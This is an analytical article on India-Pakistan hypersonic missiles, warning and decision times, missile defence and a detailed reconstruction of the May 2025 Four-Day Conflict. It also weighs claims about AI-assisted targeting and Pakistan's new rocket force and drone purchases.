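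| 700 km, about the distance to Islamabad | Agni-I | 9.5 min | 6.6 min (31% less) | 7.0 min (26% less) |

The times in the two hypersonic columns are based on constant speed, but a missile's speed varies in flight. A cruise missile accelerates at the start of its flight, which matters more on a short trip. If the Zircon lost a hypothetical 20 seconds accelerating, its time over 290 kilometers would rise from 163 to 171 seconds. A glide vehicle slows down as it flies, so its average speed over 1,500 kilometers may understate its speed on a shorter flight.

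India could also shorten flight times with the missiles it already has. Hamdan Khan notes that glide vehicles can arrive sooner than ballistic missiles flown on their usual high arcs, but not sooner than those flown on lower, flatter paths. Even on the usual arc, ballistic missiles are very fast at long range. By Mustafa's estimate, India's Agni-V could cover the 4,000 kilometers from the Andaman Islands to Beijing in about 20 minutes. The LR-AShM, at its average speed, would take 40 minutes if it could fly that far.

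### Whether two or three minutes matter

Mustafa writes that a faster BrahMos would cut Pakistan's reaction time "but not by much." The cut is small in minutes but larger as a share of the time available. If Pakistan needed three minutes (also an invented figure) to detect a launch, confirm it and reach the country's leaders, an Agni-I aimed at Islamabad would leave them 6.5 minutes to decide. A missile at Zircon's speed would leave them about 3.6 minutes, or 45 percent less. Over 290 kilometers, the higher speed would reduce their decision time from less than two minutes to zero.

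How much losing three minutes would hurt Pakistan depends on how it planned to use them. It has few interceptors. If it planned to launch its own missiles before India's arrived, the loss could be disastrous, and Pakistan would face more pressure to give field commanders launch authority in advance. If it planned to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survived, the loss would matter much less. Mustafa adds that Pakistani policymakers don't expect a massive strike without a crisis first, which would give them days to scatter their launchers. Hypersonic missiles therefore seem "overhyped" as a threat to the survival of Pakistan's arsenal, but less so as a problem for officials in Islamabad trying to identify a single incoming missile.

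Warning time also depends on when radar detects the missile, and radar can't detect objects below the horizon. India's defense ministry says ground radars can't detect the LR-AShM for most of its flight. That is plausible for a 1,500-kilometer flight, but not for the shorter flights that matter most here. On flat ground, a radar has a line of sight of about 620 kilometers to an object 30 kilometers up, which would cover most of a 700-kilometer flight. For a missile flying 50 meters above the ground, the line of sight is only about 25 kilometers. A slower missile that flies close to the ground could therefore give Pakistan less warning than a hypersonic one, though hills and the radar's power would change these distances.

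### Maneuver and missile defense

Samran Ali wrote in 2019 that nothing could shoot down hypersonic missiles. Ukraine has since reported using American Patriot missiles to intercept many Russian Kinzhals, which Russia calls hypersonic. According to Hamdan Khan, a missile must travel at about Mach 9 or 10 in its final dive to evade the best Patriot interceptor, so a Mach 7 cruise missile would probably be too slow.

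Pakistan has no Patriots, but according to Mustafa, one of its Chinese systems has a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles, and another, the LY-80, reportedly has a 60 percent chance of hitting a cruise missile with each shot. If the LY-80 got one shot at each incoming missile, India would have to fire about 25 ordinary cruise missiles to get ten through. Even if every hypersonic missile got through, using ten of them instead would save India only 15 missiles, and the ordinary ones are cheaper, which supports Mustafa's point about cost.

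Hamdan Khan answers that Pakistan can't assume India won't use a weapon just because it is superfluous. After its aircraft losses in May 2025, India might open the next conflict by firing conventional hypersonic missiles at Pakistani air defenses, air bases and missile storage sites. The danger is that some of these sites might also serve Pakistan's nuclear forces. A missile that can change course late also leaves the defender unsure of its target. This is a good reply to the claim that the missiles are superfluous, but existing missiles could hit the same bases and create much of the same danger.

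### Not knowing what the warhead is

Uncertainty about warheads is already common in South Asia. Hamdan Khan writes that almost all of India's missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. India describes the LR-AShM as an anti-ship weapon that can carry "various payloads," and TWZ suggests that versions for the army or air force could include a nuclear one.

The Stimson program's online course on missile technology covers the same problem. In an interview that South Asian Voices published with the course, Beenish Pervaiz, one of its lecturers, says the ambiguity could lead a government to mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one and escalate. She says it could also make an attacker more cautious about striking any enemy missiles, because it can't tell which are nuclear, and so the attacker may have less reason to attempt a disarming strike.

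Pervaiz cites the example of March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile that landed in Pakistan. Some analysts suspect the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead, yet Pakistan did not retaliate. The case is only partly reassuring because it involved one missile in peacetime. In a crisis, with Indian forces on alert, Pakistani officers would have had more reason to believe it was a nuclear attack.

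Debak Das, a political scientist in the same interview, thinks India's new Pralay ballistic missile should cause no major escalation in the short run if India communicates the missile's role clearly. The Pralay has a stated conventional role and a range of 150 to 500 kilometers. India tested it again on November 5, 2026, according to IANS's *India successfully tests indigenous 'Pralay' Missile* (2026). India could easily declare a conventional role for the LR-AShM too, but Pakistan could not verify the claim.

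### What a disarming strike would need

Ali and Mustafa agree that hypersonic missiles could not disarm Pakistan on their own. Mustafa writes that India would also need a huge investment in surveillance, hundreds of accurate missiles, and defenses certain to stop whatever Pakistan fired back. He considers this unlikely in the near future.

Faster missiles help only a little against launchers that move. A truck averaging 40 kilometers an hour could travel 6.3 kilometers during an Agni-I's 9.5-minute flight and 4.4 kilometers during a faster missile's 6.6-minute flight. At either distance, the truck would be out of reach of a conventional warhead aimed at its old position, so India would still have to track it. The LR-AShM carries a sensor for finding moving ships, but a launcher among other trucks on land is much harder to target than a warship at sea.

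India would then need its missile defenses to stop the survivors. If five Pakistani missiles remained, each with one warhead, and India had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping all five would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. To be 95 percent sure of stopping them all, India would need about a 99 percent chance against each one. Pakistan is also developing the Ababeel, a missile meant to carry several warheads. If each of the five missiles carried three warheads, a defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 21 percent chance of stopping all 15.

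India tested ballistic missile interceptors three times on June 10 and 11, 2026, according to Outlook India's *DRDO Completes 3 Ballistic Missile Defence Tests in 2 Days* (2026). The defense minister said India could now defend even against intercontinental missiles. Three planned tests can't establish a 99 percent success rate against a surprise salvo with decoys. The tests could still worry Pakistan or give an Indian leader too much confidence.

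### The effect on arms buying

The two articles also made different predictions about how Pakistan would respond. Ali expected India's program to pressure Pakistan to acquire its own hypersonic weapons, keep its nuclear forces at higher readiness, or be vaguer about when it would use nuclear weapons. Mustafa thought hypersonic weapons would remain unaffordable and unappealing for Pakistan in the near term, and wrote that Pakistan had expressed no wish to develop maneuverable ones. Less than two years later, the Pakistan Army tested the Fatah-2 ER.

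The test supports Ali's prediction, but it doesn't prove that India's hypersonic program was the cause. The military advertised the missile's ability to defeat missile defenses, according to Geo News' *Pakistan successfully test-fires hypersonic ballistic missile* (2026). Pakistan has been working on ways to do that for two decades, and India's interceptors would have given it a reason to continue even if India had never tested a hypersonic missile.

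Hamdan Khan's forecast lies between the two. He doesn't expect hypersonic missiles to overturn the balance, because Pakistan can respond with more warheads and launchers, decoys, hardened sites and nuclear weapons at sea. But he expects India to answer each of these, and both countries to keep building.

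## The record of the May 2025 conflict

Christopher Clary, a nonresident fellow with the Stimson program who teaches at the University at Albany, published an account of the Four-Day Conflict on May 28, 2025, eighteen days after the fighting stopped. He calls the working paper, the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a rough draft that will need several rewrites. A year later, he and Elizabeth Threlkeld revisited the conflict in the Stimson Center's *Christopher Clary* (2026), a video interview that also covers lessons from the war in Iran.

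The conflict began after gunmen killed 26 people on April 22 at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Shortly after midnight on May 7, India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure. Seven were in or near Kashmir. The other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, are deep in Pakistani Punjab, where India had not attacked since the 1971 war. India avoided military targets. It used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, firing both the BrahMos and the European SCALP-EG.

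### Debris, video and satellite images

Clary compared official briefings with press reports, videos, weapon debris and satellite images. Debris shows which weapons a country used and roughly where they came down, but not whether they did any harm. Satellite images show a cratered runway or a wrecked hangar, but can miss a damaged radar antenna.

Clary therefore considered the size of each warhead. The Yiha-III, the largest Pakistani drone whose debris he could place in India, has a warhead perhaps a tenth the size of a BrahMos's, so such drones could have done some damage that satellite images don't show. Pakistan's Fatah missiles carry much bigger warheads, and hits on Indian bases should have left visible marks. Clary found almost none and concluded that many or all of the missiles had probably missed or been intercepted by India.

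Clary also had to deal with a great deal of false information. On May 10, Pakistan's chief military spokesman said India had fired six missiles that landed in India, five of them in Amritsar. Clary found no evidence for this. Indian social media accounts spread a rumor that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, which the Indian air force denied. At least one video said to show the bombing came from another conflict. India's government made fewer claims it couldn't support, but it would not say whether it had lost any aircraft.

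### Indian aircraft losses

Pakistan said it shot down six Indian jets on May 7, but Clary found evidence for up to four. The Washington Post located three crash sites in India and identified wreckage from a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, types that Pakistan doesn't fly. A video of an alleged fourth site appeared later. Neither air force seems to have sent crewed aircraft into the other's airspace, so a jet that crashed in India was probably Indian. Clary could not establish whether missiles from Pakistani aircraft, missiles from the ground or friendly fire brought the jets down.

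The Pakistani count has since grown. Pervaiz (2026), comparing the two countries' published accounts in *One Year After Pahalgam*, quotes the retired general Khalid Kidwai's figure of eight. Kidwai's list includes a Heron drone, leaving seven crewed aircraft, the number the Pakistani writer Ahmad (2026) also gives. Indian accounts still give no total, but they describe "tactical mistakes" on the first day, which comes close to an admission.

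Indian writers attribute the losses to India's restraint, and Clary thinks that is possible. An air force would normally attack enemy air defenses before sending in its bombers. India skipped this step on May 7 to avoid killing Pakistani soldiers, so its pilots faced those defenses at full strength.

### The drone exchange, night by night

Before May 2025, India and Pakistan had never used drones to do serious damage to each other. According to India, the exchange began on the night of May 7 to 8, when Pakistan attacked fifteen places in northern and western India with drones and missiles. By May 9, India was reporting several hundred drone attacks over two nights. Indian newspapers later described most of the drones as cheap and basic. Pakistan may have sent them to clutter radar screens and make Indian air defense crews reveal their positions.

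Pakistan's military denied attacking before the night of May 9 to 10. Pakistani accounts still contain this denial, according to McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), a study for the British research group BASIC that draws on interviews with 30 experts and former officials from the two countries. Clary believes the attacks happened. His best evidence is video and eyewitness accounts of Indian guns and missiles firing on both nights, but this doesn't show what they were firing at. He found no pictures of drone debris taken on the mornings of May 8 or 9. Two nights of false alarms at so many places would be strange, but the figure of several hundred comes only from India.

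India replied on the morning of May 8 with Harpy and Harop drones, Israeli loitering munitions designed to attack air defenses, and with British-made target drones that probably served as decoys. Pakistan reported attacks or interceptions at eleven sites, and debris was found at several of them. India said it had "neutralized" an air defense radar in Lahore. Pakistan acknowledged four injured soldiers and partial damage to equipment, which gives the Indian claim some support.

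The following night was similar, though the Pakistani attack may have been larger, and it caused no clear damage in India. India said it launched armed drones at four air defense sites and destroyed one radar. Pakistan said it shot down 48 Indian drones between that evening and midday on May 9. Clary found much less video and debris from this round.

On the night of May 9 to 10, both countries used heavier weapons. Pakistan sent the larger Yiha-III drones and fired conventional ballistic missiles at India for the first time. India struck at least eleven sites, including major air bases, with cruise missiles, rockets and drones. Satellite images confirm hits on most of the bases. India cratered runways at two of them and hit large hangars at three others. Crews had started runway repairs at one base by the next day. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, judged that the damage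 would not disable the bases. Pakistan said it had caused "major damages" at fifteen Indian air bases, but India admitted only limited damage at four locations.

It is unclear who fired missiles first that night. According to some Indian reports, India intercepted a Pakistani missile shortly after midnight, and India says more arrived at its bases after 1:40 a.m. Clary puts the Indian strike on Nur Khan air base at about 3:00 a.m. Indian time. McClafferty, citing Clary and an Indian author, writes that India launched its strikes at 1:40. In Clary's paper, that is when India says Pakistan attacked, so McClafferty may have assigned the time to the wrong country.

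### What a denied attack did to the reply

India described its strikes of May 8 as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity," but Pakistanis who believed their country's denial that it had attacked India saw a second unprovoked assault in two days. Pakistan's military spokesman said India had "lost the plot," and some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the night before. On May 9, after two nights of what India called Pakistani attacks, the spokesman was still promising that Pakistan would respond.

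If Clary is right about the drones, Pakistan's commanders knew that India was retaliating, but the public did not. The public therefore expected a response that the government had already made in secret. Clary doesn't show that this pressure caused the larger attacks of May 9 to 10, but the pressure would have made stopping on May 9 harder to explain at home.

The choice of targets also caused trouble. Even Pakistanis who believed India's account could object that Pakistan had attacked fairly small Indian cities, while India had hit Karachi and Lahore, the two largest in Pakistan. India's focus on air defenses also meant that each reply prepared the way for a larger attack. Destroying a radar leaves a gap in coverage, and crews may switch off the remaining radars to avoid attracting drones that home in on their signals, which reduces coverage further. Clary suggests that Indian cruise missiles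 got through on May 10 partly because two days of drone attacks had weakened the defenses in both ways. It is hard to say how much this helped, because he knew of no commercial satellite image that confirmed a hit on any of the three radar sites India claimed that night.

When Pakistani radars went down on May 8, Pakistani officers could not have known whether India was replying in kind or clearing a path for its bombers, and India was apparently doing both. Indian commanders spoke of an "escalation control mechanism," in which measured strikes also warned Pakistan of worse to come.

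### Nur Khan and the American phone calls

Nur Khan is near Rawalpindi, and the explosions there woke people in Islamabad. The air base shares a large military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, though the division's offices are more than a kilometer away. The analyst Ankit Panda asked whether India had been "knocking on the nuclear door." Clary answers that it may have been, but at some distance.

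McClafferty is more worried and treats the strike as the crisis's most serious risk of unintended escalation. Pakistani leaders could have seen it as proof that India could destroy their nuclear command. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India was not aiming at nuclear facilities, but one said the location was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Such a message is dangerous because it works only by frightening Pakistan, and India could not control how frightened Pakistan became. A 1988 agreement bars each country from attacking the other's nuclear installations. Some of McClafferty's interviewees credited it with keeping the two sides away from those sites, but it does not protect an ordinary air base with nuclear-capable weapons nearby.

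There was little open nuclear signaling. At 7:30 a.m. on May 10, Reuters quoted Pakistan's military as saying the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. Three hours later the defense minister said there was no such meeting. Between the two statements, or shortly before them, U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke with Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and apparently got him to agree to seek a ceasefire. Clary thinks the announcement of the meeting may have prompted the call.

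The United States was reluctant to get involved at first, and on May 8 Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business." The next day, Vance phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, after receiving intelligence that CNN described as alarming. He made the call more than five hours before the strike on Nur Khan, which many accounts connect to the American alarm. McClafferty cites a later Wall Street Journal report that the intelligence concerned an Indian BrahMos launch. This explanation is puzzling because debris suggests India had already fired BrahMos missiles on May 7.

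The two armies agreed to the ceasefire over their hotline on the afternoon of May 10, after Indian officers had left an early Pakistani call unanswered. India says the ceasefire was arranged bilaterally at Pakistan's request, while Pakistan thanks Washington for it. Clary says the United States played a major role. He concedes that another country could conceivably have done the same, but none of the others that tried seems to have been as effective.

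### Whether AI chose the targets

The January 2026 article in South Asian Voices opens by claiming that India and Pakistan struck major cities and military installations "directly using artificial intelligence (AI) targeting." It identifies no strike, weapon or system to support this. Clary's paper does not discuss AI.

Better evidence comes from the Indian officer who claimed that an AI targeting system was 94 percent accurate. According to the April 2026 article in South Asian Voices, he said the system compared live data from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of records on Pakistani units, including their radio emissions, equipment and movements. He was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to praise the system, and outsiders can't check the number.

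His description makes it reasonable to believe that software helped Indian officers find some targets, but it doesn't show that AI selected the sites that made headlines. The militant headquarters at Muridke and Bahawalpur had been notorious for decades, and air bases have fixed locations. The records he described would have been more useful against radars, artillery and army units that change position, but there is the least public evidence of damage to those targets.

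India made a larger claim about defense, crediting Akashteer, an army network that combines radar data and assigns targets to guns and missiles, with stopping Pakistan's drones and missiles. The January article repeats India's description of the system as fully AI-powered and autonomous. In Clary's paper, the name appears only in the web address of a news story cited in a footnote.

Satellite images support the view that Indian air defenses as a whole did well, but they cannot show how much of that was due to Akashteer. India also had Russian S-400 missiles, anti-aircraft guns and equipment for jamming drones. Many of the Pakistani drones were of poor quality and may have been meant to draw fire, and some missiles may have missed. To judge Akashteer's contribution, an outside analyst would need records of which targets it assigned, how often officers overrode it, and what the gun crews would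 have seen without it.

### Lessons about air defense

After the conflict, the program published an explainer on drones in December 2025 and another on air defense in March 2026. In the second, *Air Defense in South Asia* (2026), the aerospace analyst Angad Singh also judges India's defenses successful overall. The explainer grades control of the air from supremacy, in which the defender can barely interfere, to denial, in which an air force can stop its enemy from flying freely without controlling the sky. By that measure, each side denied its airspace to the other's pilots in May 2025, but Pakistan could not keep out India's missiles.

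The explainer also raises the problem of cost. Suppose an attacker sends 500 drones that cost $2,000 each, and the defender fires one $100,000 missile at each of them (all three figures are invented). The attacker has spent $1 million and the defender $50 million. Guns and jammers are much cheaper to use, so a defender needs several layers of defense and a way to decide quickly which drones to fire missiles at.

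Air defense can calm a crisis by preventing the kind of damage that a government feels it must avenge. The May 2025 conflict is a partial counterexample. India's defenses limited its losses, and Pakistan's drones had done almost no harm by May 9, yet an Indian air marshal said that their "relentless attacks" led India to strike where it would hurt. Tanzeela Khalil, a Pakistani researcher interviewed for the explainer, warns that an adversary may also misread defensive action as offensive.

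### Two victories

Pervaiz finds that both countries believe they won. Indian writers think India proved it can punish Pakistan with conventional weapons without starting a nuclear war, and Modi has called this a "new normal." Pakistani writers reply that India kept its first strikes away from military targets because it was deterred. They also point to Pakistan's own restraint, such as the decision not to fire the longer-range Babur cruise missile.

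Each side can fit the facts into its own account because neither says in advance what would count as failure. India's initial caution is evidence that Pakistan deterred something, but India's strikes on eleven sites three days later show how little that caution restrained it once the fighting had started. *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026), published in Dawn, a leading Pakistani newspaper, concludes that both sides now know conventional escalation is possible below the nuclear threshold. That is closer to the Indian reading than Pakistan's official line is.

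Pervaiz's main concern is overconfidence. If both governments had kept such careful control, the fighting should not have grown so quickly. McClafferty similarly concludes from her interviews that each side thought it could manage escalation and therefore took greater risks. The interviews are good evidence of what retired officials now believe, but weaker evidence of what serving commanders thought at the time.

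### Pakistan's rocket force and new weapons

Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command in August 2025. According to Small Wars Journal's *Pakistan's Army Rocket Force* (2025), the command will operate conventional missiles, while nuclear ones stay with the Strategic Plans Division, and Pakistan has published nothing about the command's size or structure. The Pakistani journalist Kamran Yousaf and the retired Indian general Mandip Singh both think the plan predates the conflict. Yousaf's *Pakistan's new deterrence equation* (2025) relies on conversations with officials, who would not want the force to look like a hurried reaction. In *Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals* (2026), Singh considers Pakistan's May 10 operation a disaster but still writes that the force had been coming for some time.

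"Firebreak or Fuse?", a November 2025 article in South Asian Voices, presents the conflict as the strongest reason for Pakistan's decision to create a separate missile force. Pakistan had kept many of its missiles under nuclear command, which left it with few for a limited conventional response. A separate force could respond to an Indian strike on an air base without involving the nuclear command, so the author expects it to reduce the risk of nuclear use.

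The same change makes conventional missiles easier to fire. It also gives India reason to expect that Pakistan would answer such a strike in kind rather than with nuclear weapons, which might reassure India enough to try it again. The author thinks Pakistan would have to threaten economic targets as well as bases to restore the deterrent, and Munir has already mentioned a large oil refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat. The next conflict could then be less likely to go nuclear but much more destructive from its first day.

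The argument about nuclear risk is sound only if India can tell the two kinds of missile apart in flight, and separate headquarters won't help it do that. The author also predicted that Pakistan would move toward supersonic and eventually hypersonic missiles to get past Indian defenses, and the Fatah tests of late 2026 fit that prediction.

Both countries have sought new aircraft and air defenses since the ceasefire. Pakistan plans to acquire 40 Chinese J-35 stealth fighters, and China has offered it HQ-19 air defense missiles and radar aircraft, according to the January 2026 article in South Asian Voices. Within weeks of the ceasefire, India approved a plan to build its own stealth fighter. It also wants a national air and missile defense system by 2035.

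Pakistan may also soon receive far more drones than either side used in May 2025. *Пакистан закупит у Турции 100 тысяч дронов-камикадзе* (2026), from the Kyrgyz outlet K-News, and *Savunma sanayiinde dev ihracat*, from the Turkish outlet Turktime, report a three-year deal between the Turkish company Pasifik Teknoloji and Pakistan's state-owned NRTC for 100,000 Merküt attack drones. K-News adds that Pakistan will assemble some of the equipment itself and that the price is undisclosed. The deal may date from September, when Yeni Akit's *Gündemi sallayacak anlaşma* (2026) reported a Turkish order of that size. These are small outlets, and the number is provisional until a major outlet or either government confirms it.

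If the claim is correct, Pakistan would receive about 90 drones a day for three years. The Merküt is a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. Most drones of this type fly only ten or twenty kilometers, so they would threaten soldiers and villages along the Line of Control more than air bases or nuclear sites deep inside India.
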